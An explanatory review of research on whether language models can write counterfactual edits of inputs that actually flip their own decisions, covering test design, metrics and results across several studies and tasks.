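# Self-generated counterfactual explanations from language models: when models can produce them and whether their own predictions agree

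## What a self-generated counterfactual explanation is and how it is tested

A self-generated counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input, written by the language model that judged the original, which the model says would have changed its decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, gives an example with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model was asked whether a candidate's résumé suited a senior software engineering job, and it answered no. It was then asked for an edit of at most five words that would turn the answer into a yes, and it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. When asked the same question about the edited résumé in a new conversation, the model answered yes.

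Most explanations that a model gives of itself are hard to check. If the model had written that the candidate lacked relevant training, no single experiment would settle whether that was the reason. An edited résumé implies that the model would change its decision, which anyone with access to the model can test. Such edits could also reveal problems an employer would want to know about, such as bias. Madsen and colleagues recall a hiring system at Amazon that marked candidates down for belonging to a women's chess club and up for belonging to a chess club. For a rejected member of a women's chess club, a correct counterfactual might delete only the word "women's".

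### The smallest change that alters the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without having to understand the system's internals. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system gave one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another if those variables had taken other, stated values while everything else stayed the same.

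Many changes would satisfy that definition. An income of £10 million would presumably secure the loan too. The ideal counterfactual is therefore the one that changes least:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and f(x′) is the model's decision on x′. The target label y′ is the different decision that x′ is meant to produce, and d measures the distance between two inputs. For systems with numerical outputs, Wachter and colleagues solved a softened version of the problem. They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), which penalises both missing the target and moving far from the original input, and raised the weight λ until the output was close enough to the target.

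The notion of a "closest possible world" comes from philosophy, above all from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis opens with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that Lewis takes the sentence to be about worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as much as that allows. The sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in all of those worlds. Worlds where kangaroos also walk on crutches differ too much from ours to count.

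The formula doesn't specify what counts as close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from W. V. Quine, who imagined Julius Caesar commanding the troops in the Korean War. One speaker might say that Caesar would have dropped the atom bomb, another that he would have used catapults, and Quine thought that only the speaker's purpose could decide between them. Lewis responded that context, including the speaker's purposes, limits which possibilities count.

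In a computed counterfactual, the choice of d determines which counterfactual counts as closest, and it can change the explanation a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades, then searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. After the researchers scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the search returned a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. They also suggested offering several counterfactuals, because the closest one may depend on something the person cannot change and so may not be the most helpful.

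### Who writes the counterfactual

Counterfactuals for a text classifier usually come from a search or from a second model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a search program that swaps keywords in a film review, such as "terrible" for "great", and tries each version on the classifier until one changes the decision. Alternatively, a separate language model, often trained on examples that people wrote, proposes the changed texts, and the classifier only filters them. Madsen and colleagues object that people have no insight into the classifier, so there is little reason to think that a model trained on their examples represents how the classifier behaves.

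Filtering guarantees that the surviving edits work, so their success doesn't show whether the classifier could have come up with them. When the deciding model writes the edit itself, it normally gives a single version that nobody has tested yet, so the edit can be wrong. There is some reason to hope it will be right, because the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both the decision and the edit. The model could in principle draw on or simulate its own decision process when it writes the edit.

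However, a model that rewrites a text is not always explaining its own decision. Researchers often give a model a text with a human-assigned label and ask it to rewrite the text to fit a different label. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) distinguish their work from such studies because those studies never establish what the model itself would have decided. This matters when the model disagrees with the human labellers. Suppose people labelled a review positive but the model classifies it as negative. If asked to make the review negative, the model could return it unchanged, and the test would count this as a success.

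One remedy is to discard every input that the model classifies wrongly, as Madsen and colleagues did. This keeps those inputs from distorting the scores, but it also removes the model's mistakes from the test, and people may particularly want those explained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an evaluation should treat incorrect decisions just like correct ones, because human labels bring in human ideas of what the model should do. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the model's answer, right or wrong, and picking the target label from the remaining options.

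### Decision, rewriting, re-prediction

The test has three steps. First, the model receives an input and a question with a fixed set of answers. In one task from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, for example, the model reads a description of an invented person and answers yes or no on a matter such as a loan.

In the second, the researchers name the target label and ask the model to revise the input so that its answer would become that label. They can ask for the revision directly or use rationale-based prompting, which asks the model to first name the parts of the input behind its decision and then change only those.

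The third step is re-prediction. The researchers give the changed input to the same model, ask the same question as in the first step, and record the decision. The question needs to be identical because a different wording could change the answer by itself. Chance could also change the answer, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero the model takes the most likely word each time, but above zero its decision on a borderline input may change from one run to the next without any edit.

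Re-prediction should also happen in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains neither the first decision nor the request for an explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that if the model can still read an instruction to make the answer yes, it may answer yes because of the instruction, whatever the edited résumé contains. The edit is also supposed to show what the model would have decided if it had been given this résumé originally, with no earlier conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the third step with and without the earlier conversation and found that including it often changed the result, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

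In the second step, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for a revision that would change "your answer" in the loan scenarios, but for film reviews they asked for one that would change the sentiment of the review. The film-review request does not mention the model's own behaviour, so a model can meet it by writing a review that people would call positive. Re-prediction tests whether the model would also call it positive.

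### The measures, on five invented inputs

A hypothetical model sorts one-line job applications into reject, hold and interview. Each line reads "Applicant has 2 years of experience and a biology degree", and only the degree subject varies. Unknown to its users, the model ignores the degree. It rejects anyone with less than 3 years of experience, holds those with 3 or 4, and picks those with 5 or more for interview. It has rejected all five applicants below, and the target label for each is interview.

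| Degree in the original | What the model changed | Re-prediction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2 years to 5 | Interview | 1 of 10 words (10%) |
| History | 2 years to 9, and added "with distinction" | Interview | 3 of 12 words (25%) |
| Chemistry | 2 years to 4 | Hold | 1 of 10 words (10%) |
| Law | Law degree to computing degree | Reject | 1 of 10 words (10%) |
| Music | Returned only a full stop | None | None |

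*Generation rate* is the share of requests that yield a usable changed input, regardless of what the model then predicts for it. Four of the five requests yielded one, so the rate is 80%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues likewise screen out stray punctuation marks and texts much shorter than the original.

*Validity* is the share of changed inputs for which re-prediction gives the target label. Two of the four usable edits led to an interview, so validity is 50%. Validity should be reported with the generation rate, because a model that produced only one usable edit in a hundred attempts would have a validity of 100% if that edit led to the target label.

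*Flip rate* is the share of changed inputs on which the decision differs from the original. The chemistry graduate moved from reject to hold, which counts as a flip even though it misses the target, so the flip rate is three in four, or 75%. When there are only two possible labels, every flip reaches the target, so flip rate and validity are equal.

*Edit distance* is the amount of text changed, usually as a percentage of the longer of the two texts. The history edit replaces one word and adds two, and the new line has twelve words, so its edit distance is 3/12, or 25%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues average edit distance over valid edits only, which gives 17.5% here. The average over all four usable edits would be just under 14%. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) instead reports closeness, which is one minus the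 edit distance, so the biology edit would score 0.90 and the history edit 0.75.

*Minimality* is how close a changed input comes to the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, in this case to interview. For these applicants, that change is three more years of experience. The biology edit makes exactly this change. The history edit adds seven years and the words "with distinction", which have no effect on the decision. A low edit distance is weak evidence of minimality. If the model had written 9 and left out "with distinction", the edit distance would have fallen to 10%, the same as for the biology edit, but the applicant would still have four more years than necessary.

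Measuring minimality properly requires knowing the decision boundary, which separates inputs the model judges one way from those it judges the other way. The example stipulates this boundary. Nobody can try every possible rewriting of a real paragraph, so Kalyvas and colleagues caution that their closeness scores do not show that an edit is the smallest possible. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables of data in which they could try every input, which let them measure how much further each valid edit went than necessary.

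### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people, from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually determines the model's behaviour. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge consults a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the system reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

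Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does it prove an explanation faithful if it helps users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

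Re-prediction is appealing largely because it needs no human judge. Madsen and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues both call the share of successful edits "faithfulness". This is a narrower use of the word than usual, because the test only establishes whether one particular edit changes one decision. An explanation could pass while leaving out most of what the decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing and to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A success rate over many inputs is a partial measure of this, even though each test is pass or fail.

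### What a pass or a failure can show

A model can pass this test without self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that it may just reproduce human behaviour well enough when it classifies and when it edits. Most readers of English would expect a review to become positive if "terrible" became "great". A model that reproduces this judgement will make that edit and then classify the result as positive, even if it has no information about itself that a stranger would lack. A pass is stronger evidence of self-knowledge when the model decides in ways people would not expect, as with the chess club, because common judgement then leads to the wrong edit.

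Rewriting the whole input is an even easier way to pass. A model asked to make a hostile film review positive could replace it with two sentences of praise. The counterfactual would be valid, but the reader wouldn't learn which part of the original counted against the film. A change to a single number can also be larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A model places him at high risk of heart disease and explains that 110 would have meant low risk. Suppose the model would already have answered low risk at 130. The explanation is then true, but it leaves the patient aiming for a drop of 25 points when 5 would have changed the answer.

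Even a small edit that passes the test may not isolate what changed the model's decision. In the résumé case, the model changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS", which altered both the name of the degree and its subject. The subject is much more likely to be the cause, but the test did not separate the two. An edit also doesn't show whether the factors it leaves unchanged matter. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Kalyvas and colleagues describe successful edits as useful evidence about a model's behaviour that gives no direct access to its reasoning, which seems right.

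Madsen and colleagues consider failures less informative than passes, because a different prompt or another attempt might have produced an edit that worked. A failure therefore does not establish that the model is incapable of explaining the decision. But someone who follows the model's advice about a résumé and is rejected again has still received a false explanation, even if another prompt might have produced a correct one. Madsen and colleagues therefore tried several wordings of their requests, and they treat even one natural wording that yields unfaithful explanations as a serious problem.

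Mayne and colleagues list three things a model needs in order to write edits that are both valid and minimal. It must make consistent decisions, be able to compare the sizes of possible changes, and be able to predict its own answer to another input (self-prediction). If a model fails to write such an edit, we can't tell from the failure alone which of these it lacked.

Sometimes the model fails because it lacks skill at the task. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a word problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, 2 more pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22; 3.5 pounds would have worked. In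 a fresh context, the model answered its revised problem with 26. If it had answered 25, the test would have recorded a pass even though both the revision and the answer were wrong. Because the model could not reliably do the arithmetic, it is hard to say what the failure reveals about self-knowledge.

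## The first re-prediction tests on text

Before language models could explain themselves, researchers tested explanations by altering the input. If a method marked certain words as important, they removed those words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence scores are often unavailable for chat models, so in 2023 Huang and co-authors asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence in its classification of a sentence and the importance of each word. Madsen and colleagues report that these scores were poorly calibrated and that ChatGPT tended not to classify a text as positive or negative when information was missing. Madsen and colleagues' test, the first to work for counterfactuals that a language model writes about its own decisions, doesn't need scores. The model chooses from a short list of answers that includes "unknown", so the researchers can count "unknown" answers as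 results.

### Five models, four tasks and three kinds of explanation

Madsen and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion weights), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI updates them often, which would make the results impossible to reproduce. They also feared that the licence terms could make them liable for damages if they published unflattering findings.

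The largest of the four datasets, IMDB, has 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. bAbI-1 has 1,000 short artificial stories about who went where, and MCTest has 600 multiple-choice questions about short stories. RTE has 277 pairs of a paragraph and a statement, and the task is to judge whether the statement follows from the paragraph. The researchers ran each request once at a temperature of 0.1, copying the settings of a public chat service so that the models would behave as they do for ordinary users.

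To get a counterfactual for a film review, the researchers asked the model to change the review's sentiment, for example to positive, with as few edits as possible. Unlike in the résumé example, they made this request in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier decision. They then ran the re-prediction in a third conversation.

The researchers compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model listed the words needed to determine the sentiment, and the researchers replaced them with "REDACTED". In the other, known as redaction, the model made the replacements itself. Either kind of explanation counts as faithful if the model answers "unknown" when asked to classify the masked text.

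### Counterfactuals worked only on film reviews

IMDB was the only task on which Llama 2 and Mistral wrote counterfactuals that consistently changed their own decisions. Falcon did poorly on all four tasks. Larger models generally did better across the three kinds of explanation, but Falcon was an exception, especially for counterfactuals. Falcon 40B was even slightly less accurate than Falcon 7B at the tasks themselves. Kalyvas and colleagues concluded in 2026 that success depends mainly on model size.

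The most faithful kind of explanation varied by model and task. On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues found counterfactuals more faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Mistral's word lists for these reviews were far better than any other model's, including those of Llama 2 70B, which has ten times as many weights. Llama 2 70B wrote good word lists only for bAbI-1 and RTE, where its counterfactuals did badly. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

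Some examples from Llama 2 70B help explain these differences. One review calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent. Asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 replaced almost all of it with praise. In the new version, the American feel of the setting adds to the atmosphere. Llama 2 classified this text as positive, so the counterfactual passed.

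The other two kinds of explanation failed on the same review. Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words, but it still answered "negative" after the researchers masked both. When it did the masking itself, it covered "Kelly", "America" and "Irish", left "awful" and "worst" in place, and again answered "negative".

The counterfactual test was easier to pass because Llama 2 could add any amount of praise, whereas for the other two explanations it had to remove every sign of the reviewer's opinion without adding anything. The pass therefore doesn't show that the model understood its verdict any better when it wrote the counterfactual. It also shows that the request for few edits did little to constrain the model.

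In a bAbI-1 story, Mary goes back to the office and John goes back to the bathroom. Asked for a version in which Mary is in the hallway, Llama 2 70B changed "office" to "hallway". But when it read the new story in a fresh context, it answered that Mary was in the office, so the counterfactual was unfaithful. Its list of important words for the original story passed the equivalent test, because it answered "unknown" when "back" and "office" were masked. The counterfactual's failure seems to have come from misreading a very simple story, and tells us little about whether Llama 2 knew why it had given its first answer.

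The choice of answers created a different problem on RTE. One paragraph reports that Microsoft is raising the storage allowance of its Hotmail email service to 250MB. The researchers asked Llama 2 to edit the paragraph so that it no longer implied that Hotmail had raised its capacity to 250MB. Llama 2 replaced the figure with "a change in its storage policy", which met the request. But it then answered "unknown" instead of "no", so the edit counted as a failure.

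Madsen and colleagues note that counterfactuals don't need the "unknown" option, but they kept it so that the question would be the same for every type of explanation. An answer of "unknown" counts as a pass for word lists and redactions but as a failure for counterfactuals. On a task where "this doesn't follow" and "I can't tell" are so close in meaning, the extra option may explain some of the low scores.

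### Discarded inputs and different wordings

The researchers kept only inputs that the model had classified correctly. If Llama 2 had misclassified the Ned Kelly review as positive, it could have met the request for a positive version by returning the review unchanged.

Discarding such cases prevents false passes, but it makes models harder to compare, because each model gets different inputs wrong and is therefore scored on a different set of texts. Madsen and colleagues add that the remaining texts may contain more of one label than another. They also discarded refusals, so the scores cover only the edits that models produced.

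They tried six wordings of the counterfactual request on Llama 2 70B. Three named the target label, and the other three asked only for the opposite of the current sentiment or for a different answer. In each group of three, one wording asked about the text itself, one about how "you" would classify it, and one about how "a human" would. They changed the classification question to match.

Naming the target made little difference except on bAbI-1 and MCTest, where more than one answer can count as correct if the target is left out. Changing "you" to "a human" also had little effect. The researchers had thought this wording might matter if the model could represent its own behaviour. The result is consistent with a model that answers both questions from the same general sense of how people read, but it is weak evidence for this because the researchers had already discarded the inputs on which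 the model disagreed with the human label. "You" and "a human" would most clearly call for different edits on those inputs.

The six wordings gave such similar results that a badly phrased prompt is unlikely to explain the failures on the other tasks. This doesn't prove that the models can't explain themselves. Madsen and colleagues worry about even a single failing prompt because ordinary users may not question the reply they get.

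One passing example also shows how easily a test can go wrong. Only one of the six wordings tried on the story about Mary led to a pass, and the text given back to Llama 2 in that case still included the model's own comment that a human would now answer "hallway". The researchers' procedure was meant to remove such comments, which their test cannot check. This comment also gave away the target label, and starting a new conversation did not prevent this because the comment was part of the input.

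### Food recalls and film reviews

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three newer and fairly small models, Google's Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B) and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used 200 film review snippets of one to three sentences and the titles of 200 official food recalls. For each recall, the model had to choose the type of hazard from six labels: biological, allergens, chemical, foreign bodies, fraud, or "organoleptic aspects" (faults of taste, smell and appearance).

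The researchers requested the counterfactual in the same conversation as the first decision. For the film reviews, they asked for a version that would "flip your assessment" while changing as few words as possible. One snippet reads, "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast ..." Llama 3 8B kept the first sentence and changed the second to "And indeed, these are more than just hints."

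The request did not name a target label, and Randl and colleagues counted any change of decision as success. Their "validity" is therefore a flip rate. For film reviews, which have only two labels, this equals the rate of switching to a specified target label.

| Task | Model | Classification score (F1) | Flip rate | Similarity of successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls | Gemma 2B | 0.30 | 11% | 0.95 |
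| Food recalls | Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 41% | 0.94 |
| Food recalls | Llama 3 8B | 0.34 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 39% | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 7B | 0.90 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 94% | 0.85 |

The classification score measures how well the model did the original task, averaged over the labels, and a perfect score is 1. Similarity is the share of text that the original and the edit have in common, in the same order, so 1 means they are identical.

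Edits by Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B almost always changed the models' own verdicts on film reviews, but Gemma 7B rewrote much more of the text. Gemma 2B classified the reviews nearly as well as Gemma 7B, yet its edits worked less than half as often, so being able to classify a review was evidently not enough to write an edit that would change the classification.

On food recalls, most edits failed with all three models. The models usually found the right word but didn't replace it with evidence of a different hazard. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold type, and Llama 3 tended to replace it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The edits that worked were usually small.

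Randl and colleagues suggest that naming a target label could help. That seems plausible for these failures, since a request to change the label from "biological" to "foreign bodies" would rule out "e. coli". But the models were also poor at classifying the recalls, and a clearer request would not fix that.

### Agreement with human judgement

For both tasks, people had marked the words they considered most informative. Randl and colleagues compared these with the words each model changed in its counterfactual, and with the phrases the model picked when asked what had most influenced its decision. They calculated a correlation for each text.

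On food recalls, the models clearly tended to pick out the phrases that people had marked. The words they changed in counterfactuals matched the human markings to some extent for Llama 3 8B, but not for either Gemma model. On film reviews, how well the picked-out phrases matched the markings varied widely from text to text, and no other kind of explanation correlated with the markings. So even where counterfactuals worked best, the models didn't consistently change the words that people had marked. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a review usually contains several words that could be changed to alter its tone.

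Randl and colleagues also masked words in order of importance, a fifth of the text at a time, to see how soon the decision changed. If an explanation is faithful, masking its highest-ranked words first should change the decision early, and masking its lowest-ranked words first should change it late. For Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on film reviews, the words that counterfactuals changed and the words that people marked did best on this test. On food recalls, counterfactuals did well for Llama 3 8B but were among the worst explanations for the Gemma models.

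The models' explanations did not generally agree with internal measures of how strongly each word influences the output. Because human markings did well on the masking test without any access to the model, Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they imitate human judgement. This is an interpretation, and the internal measures are imperfect guides to what a model uses. But the argument is consistent with Madsen and colleagues' earlier suggestion that general human knowledge might be enough to pass the test.

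### Why the later version was less optimistic

The 2024 paper called counterfactuals a promising alternative to SHAP and LIME, provided that researchers tailor the prompt to the task and check that each counterfactual works. SHAP and LIME are older methods that estimate each word's importance by running the classifier on many altered copies of the text. The experiments did not include either method, so the paper based its case on how easy counterfactuals are to check and how close the successful ones were to the original text.

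In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to models with 1B to 70B parameters and to three classification tasks. They found that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. They also found that counterfactuals were "not even necessarily valid", meaning that they might not change the model's prediction.

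The new conclusion was mostly a change of emphasis. The 2024 flip rates of 11% to 41% on food recalls had already shown that many counterfactuals fail. The conclusion also didn't depend on the third task, because an earlier preprint of *Mind the Gap* reached it with two. Mayne and colleagues still cite this line of work as showing that models typically produce valid counterfactuals. That fairly describes Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on film reviews, but not any of the three 2024 models on food recalls.

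The 2025 paper's remedy is to generate several counterfactuals at a high temperature, test each one and keep those that work. Randl and colleagues give a formula for estimating how many attempts this will take, and they found the method 16 times faster than SHAP on average. As a simple illustration, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance would take nine attempts at Llama 3 8B's 29% success rate on food recalls, and 26 at Gemma 2B's 11%.

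In practice, attempts on the same text are not independent. A model that keeps putting "salmonella" in bold will keep failing, which is a reason to raise the temperature so that the attempts vary more. Retrying gives users an explanation that works, but it weakens the evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that finds a working edit on the ninth try has also wrongly predicted eight times that its edit would work.

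### What success on film reviews can show

Film reviews make this test unusually easy. The two labels are opposites and most English opinion words have antonyms, so swapping one adjective is often enough to change the label. Words like "salmonella" have no antonym, so to change the label of a text about a food recall, a model needs some idea of where one category ends and another begins.

Success on film reviews shows that a model can write in a requested tone and recognise that tone when it reads the result. Falcon and Gemma 2B often failed to do this, so it is worth checking. Randl and colleagues are similarly modest, claiming that a counterfactual can indicate whether the model understood the task but does not necessarily explain its internal processes.

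A film review could provide a harder test if the model had to find the smallest edit that changed its classification. Llama 2 70B still classified the Ned Kelly review as negative after the researchers masked "awful" and "worst", so some of the remaining text, perhaps the complaint about the accent or the one about the setting, was enough for a negative classification. Knowing antonyms would not be enough to identify which complaint it was, and Llama 2 did not have to identify it because it rewrote the whole review.

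## Agreement across seven models and six tasks

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models on film reviews and five other tasks, most of which require more than swapping an opinion word. The models could nearly always write a changed input when asked. How often they then gave the answer the change was meant to produce depended heavily on the task. Most models did so almost every time on film reviews but hardly ever on school maths.

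### Models, tasks and target labels

All seven are open models that anyone can download, and all of them came out by early 2025. Six form pairs of a smaller and a larger model: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral (7B and 24B) and Google's Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). The seventh is a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers used six existing datasets:

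- DiscrimEval describes invented people and asks for a yes-or-no decision about each, such as whether to grant a loan.
- FolkTexts describes people from US census survey records and asks for a prediction, for example whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- Twitter Financial News contains tweets about companies and markets, which the model labels as good, bad or neutral news for investors.
- SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, which are positive or negative.
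- GSM8K contains school maths problems in words. Each answer is a whole number.
- MGNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Each task's answer is either a single number or one of a short list of options, so a program can check the re-prediction. The researchers left out open-ended tasks such as search because people would have had to judge the answers.

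The target label was a random choice from the answers the model had not given. In tasks with two labels, it was always the other label. For a maths problem, it was a different whole number. A random target can be awkward, especially in maths.

The filter removes stray punctuation and very short replies but does not check whether the text makes sense, so a high generation rate shows only that the model attempted the task.

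The figures below come from the study's preprint and are for direct requests at a temperature of zero. The researchers mention samples of 250 texts. At that size, a validity near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Models nearly always produce a rewriting

In 33 of the 42 combinations of model and task, the model produced a usable text at least 90% of the time. Gemma 2 9B was the main exception. Its generation rate was 16% on decisions about people, 19% on maths and 0.2% on census records, but between 93% and 99% on the other three tasks. Gemma 2 27B managed at least 97% on all six. The smaller Gemma was clearly able to edit text, and it's not obvious what the three tasks it failed on have in common. (A rate of 0.2% can't come from 250 texts, where a single success would be 0.4%, so the census sample was presumably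 larger.)

Llama 3.1 8B also fell short fairly often. It produced a usable text for 67% of maths problems and 72% of film reviews.

The share of requests that produce a working explanation is the generation rate multiplied by validity. For Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, this is 72% × 42%, or about 30%. For Gemma 2 9B on decisions about people, it is 37% × 16%, or about 6%. The larger models almost always produced an explanation, so their share is close to their validity.

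Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write in the published abstract that models "sometimes struggle" to generate counterfactuals. Another version has "often", but "sometimes" fits these generation rates better.

### Validity by task

The table gives validity in a fresh context, as a percentage of the changed inputs.

| Task | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | R1 32B |
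|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 42 | 94 | 84 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| Decisions about people | 33 | 90 | 86 | 84 | 37 | 84 | 84 |
| Financial tweets | 65 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 86 | 75 | 77 |
| Sentence pairs | 61 | 87 | 58 | 84 | 91 | 23 | 72 |
| Census records | 6 | 67 | 68 | 53 | 0 | 100 | 34 |
| School maths | 4 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Five of the seven models scored between 92% and 99% on film reviews, and no model scored above 13% on maths. Of the 35 results on the other five tasks, 19 are 80% or higher and seven are below 50%. One of those seven, Gemma 2 9B's 0% on census records, hardly counts because the model produced almost nothing to test.

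The researchers conclude that language models are "still far from" being able to explain their own predictions counterfactually. That seems too sweeping for Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral 24B on most of these tasks, but it fits the results on maths and, for several models, on census records.

The census results are probably the most interesting in the table. They range from 6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for Gemma 2 27B, even excluding the near-empty result for Gemma 2 9B. A census record lists facts such as age, schooling, occupation and hours worked, so to write a valid edit, the model has to judge how much more schooling or how many more hours would make it predict a higher income. This is much closer to predicting its own behaviour than swapping opinion words is. DeepSeek-R1 32B succeeded about a third of the time and Mistral 24B about half the time.

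Gemma 2 27B's perfect score is harder to interpret. Its valid edits changed 14% of the text on average, so it didn't replace entire records. It may have had rough information about where its own predictions change, or it may have changed values so much that any reader would have revised the prediction. Edit distance can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't measure how much a number changes.

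Models changed the largest share of the text in film reviews, the task with the highest validity. Valid edits changed between 42% of the text (Llama 3.1 70B) and 80% (Llama 3.1 8B). These shares are high partly because the reviews are short. Three new words in a ten-word sentence make an edit distance of 30%. On decisions about people, where the descriptions are longer, Mistral 24B reached 84% validity with edits that changed only 14% of the text on average.

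The preprint's prose and tables don't always agree. In one passage, the researchers report validity of 89% to 100% for both Llama models and Mistral 24B on decisions about people, but their table shows that those are the generation rates. Validity for the three models was 33%, 90% and 84%. The mistake matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote a usable text 89% of the time but gave the intended answer for only a third of those texts.

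### Two ways to get a maths problem wrong

The very low maths scores could reflect poor self-knowledge, poor arithmetic or both. Llama 3.1 70B's attempt at the problem about a box of sweets shows how the two get mixed up. The original sum, with brownies tripling the first weight and gummy worms doubling the total, was

(2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16

The target was 25. If the first weight is w, the answer to the problem is (3w + 2) × 2, or 6w + 4, which equals 25 when w is 3.5. Llama chose 3, which gives

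(3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22

So the model made an error in rewriting and missed the target by 3. It made a separate error in solving when it answered 26 in a fresh context. The test recorded the two errors as one failure.

The random target also made this request harder than it looks, because changing one of the problem's four numbers to another whole number cannot produce 25. The edit has to use a fraction, such as 3.5 pounds, or change two numbers. For example, the box could start with 1 pound and the gummy worms could multiply the total by five, since (1 × 3 + 2) × 5 = 25. Llama's edit would have been correct if the target had been 22.

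If a model wrote a correct revision 40% of the time and independently solved the revised problem correctly 30% of the time, both steps would succeed in 12% of cases, close to Llama 3.1 70B's validity of 13%. A model that revised almost perfectly but rarely solved the revised problem could get the same score, as could the reverse. Using a reliable solver to find the true answer to every revised problem could distinguish these cases. If most of the true answers matched the targets, the low validity would be due to solving errors.

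Strictly, the test is whether this model would answer 25 to the revised problem, whatever the correct answer is. A model that could predict its regular errors well enough could allow for them when revising the problem. But a model that can't do the arithmetic reliably is unlikely to predict its own mistakes, and the natural way to meet the request is to aim for a problem whose correct answer is 25.

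The models also had to answer without written working. Writing down 9, 11 and 22 in turn is easy, but a model that must state the result at once has to do every step internally. Benchmark scores for GSM8K usually come from models that write out their steps. *On Counterfactual Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (Zafar, 2025), a talk by one of the study's authors, contrasted models' high accuracy on the standard versions of GSM8K and FolkTexts with their trouble writing counterfactual versions. For maths, that contrast is fair only if the accuracy figures also come from models that answered without working. Otherwise, the lack of working may explain part of the gap.

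Chance also raises validity more on some tasks than others. If an edit muddles a film review so badly that the model's verdict is arbitrary, the verdict will still match the target about half the time, but an arbitrary answer to a maths problem will almost never be exactly 25. A validity of 50% would therefore be about chance level on film reviews and far above it on maths.

On two-label tasks, a model with no ability would normally score close to zero, rather than the 50% expected from a coin toss. At a temperature of zero, a model that makes an irrelevant edit will usually repeat its first verdict. Llama 3.1 8B's 42% on film reviews therefore probably means that many of its edits left the original impression intact.

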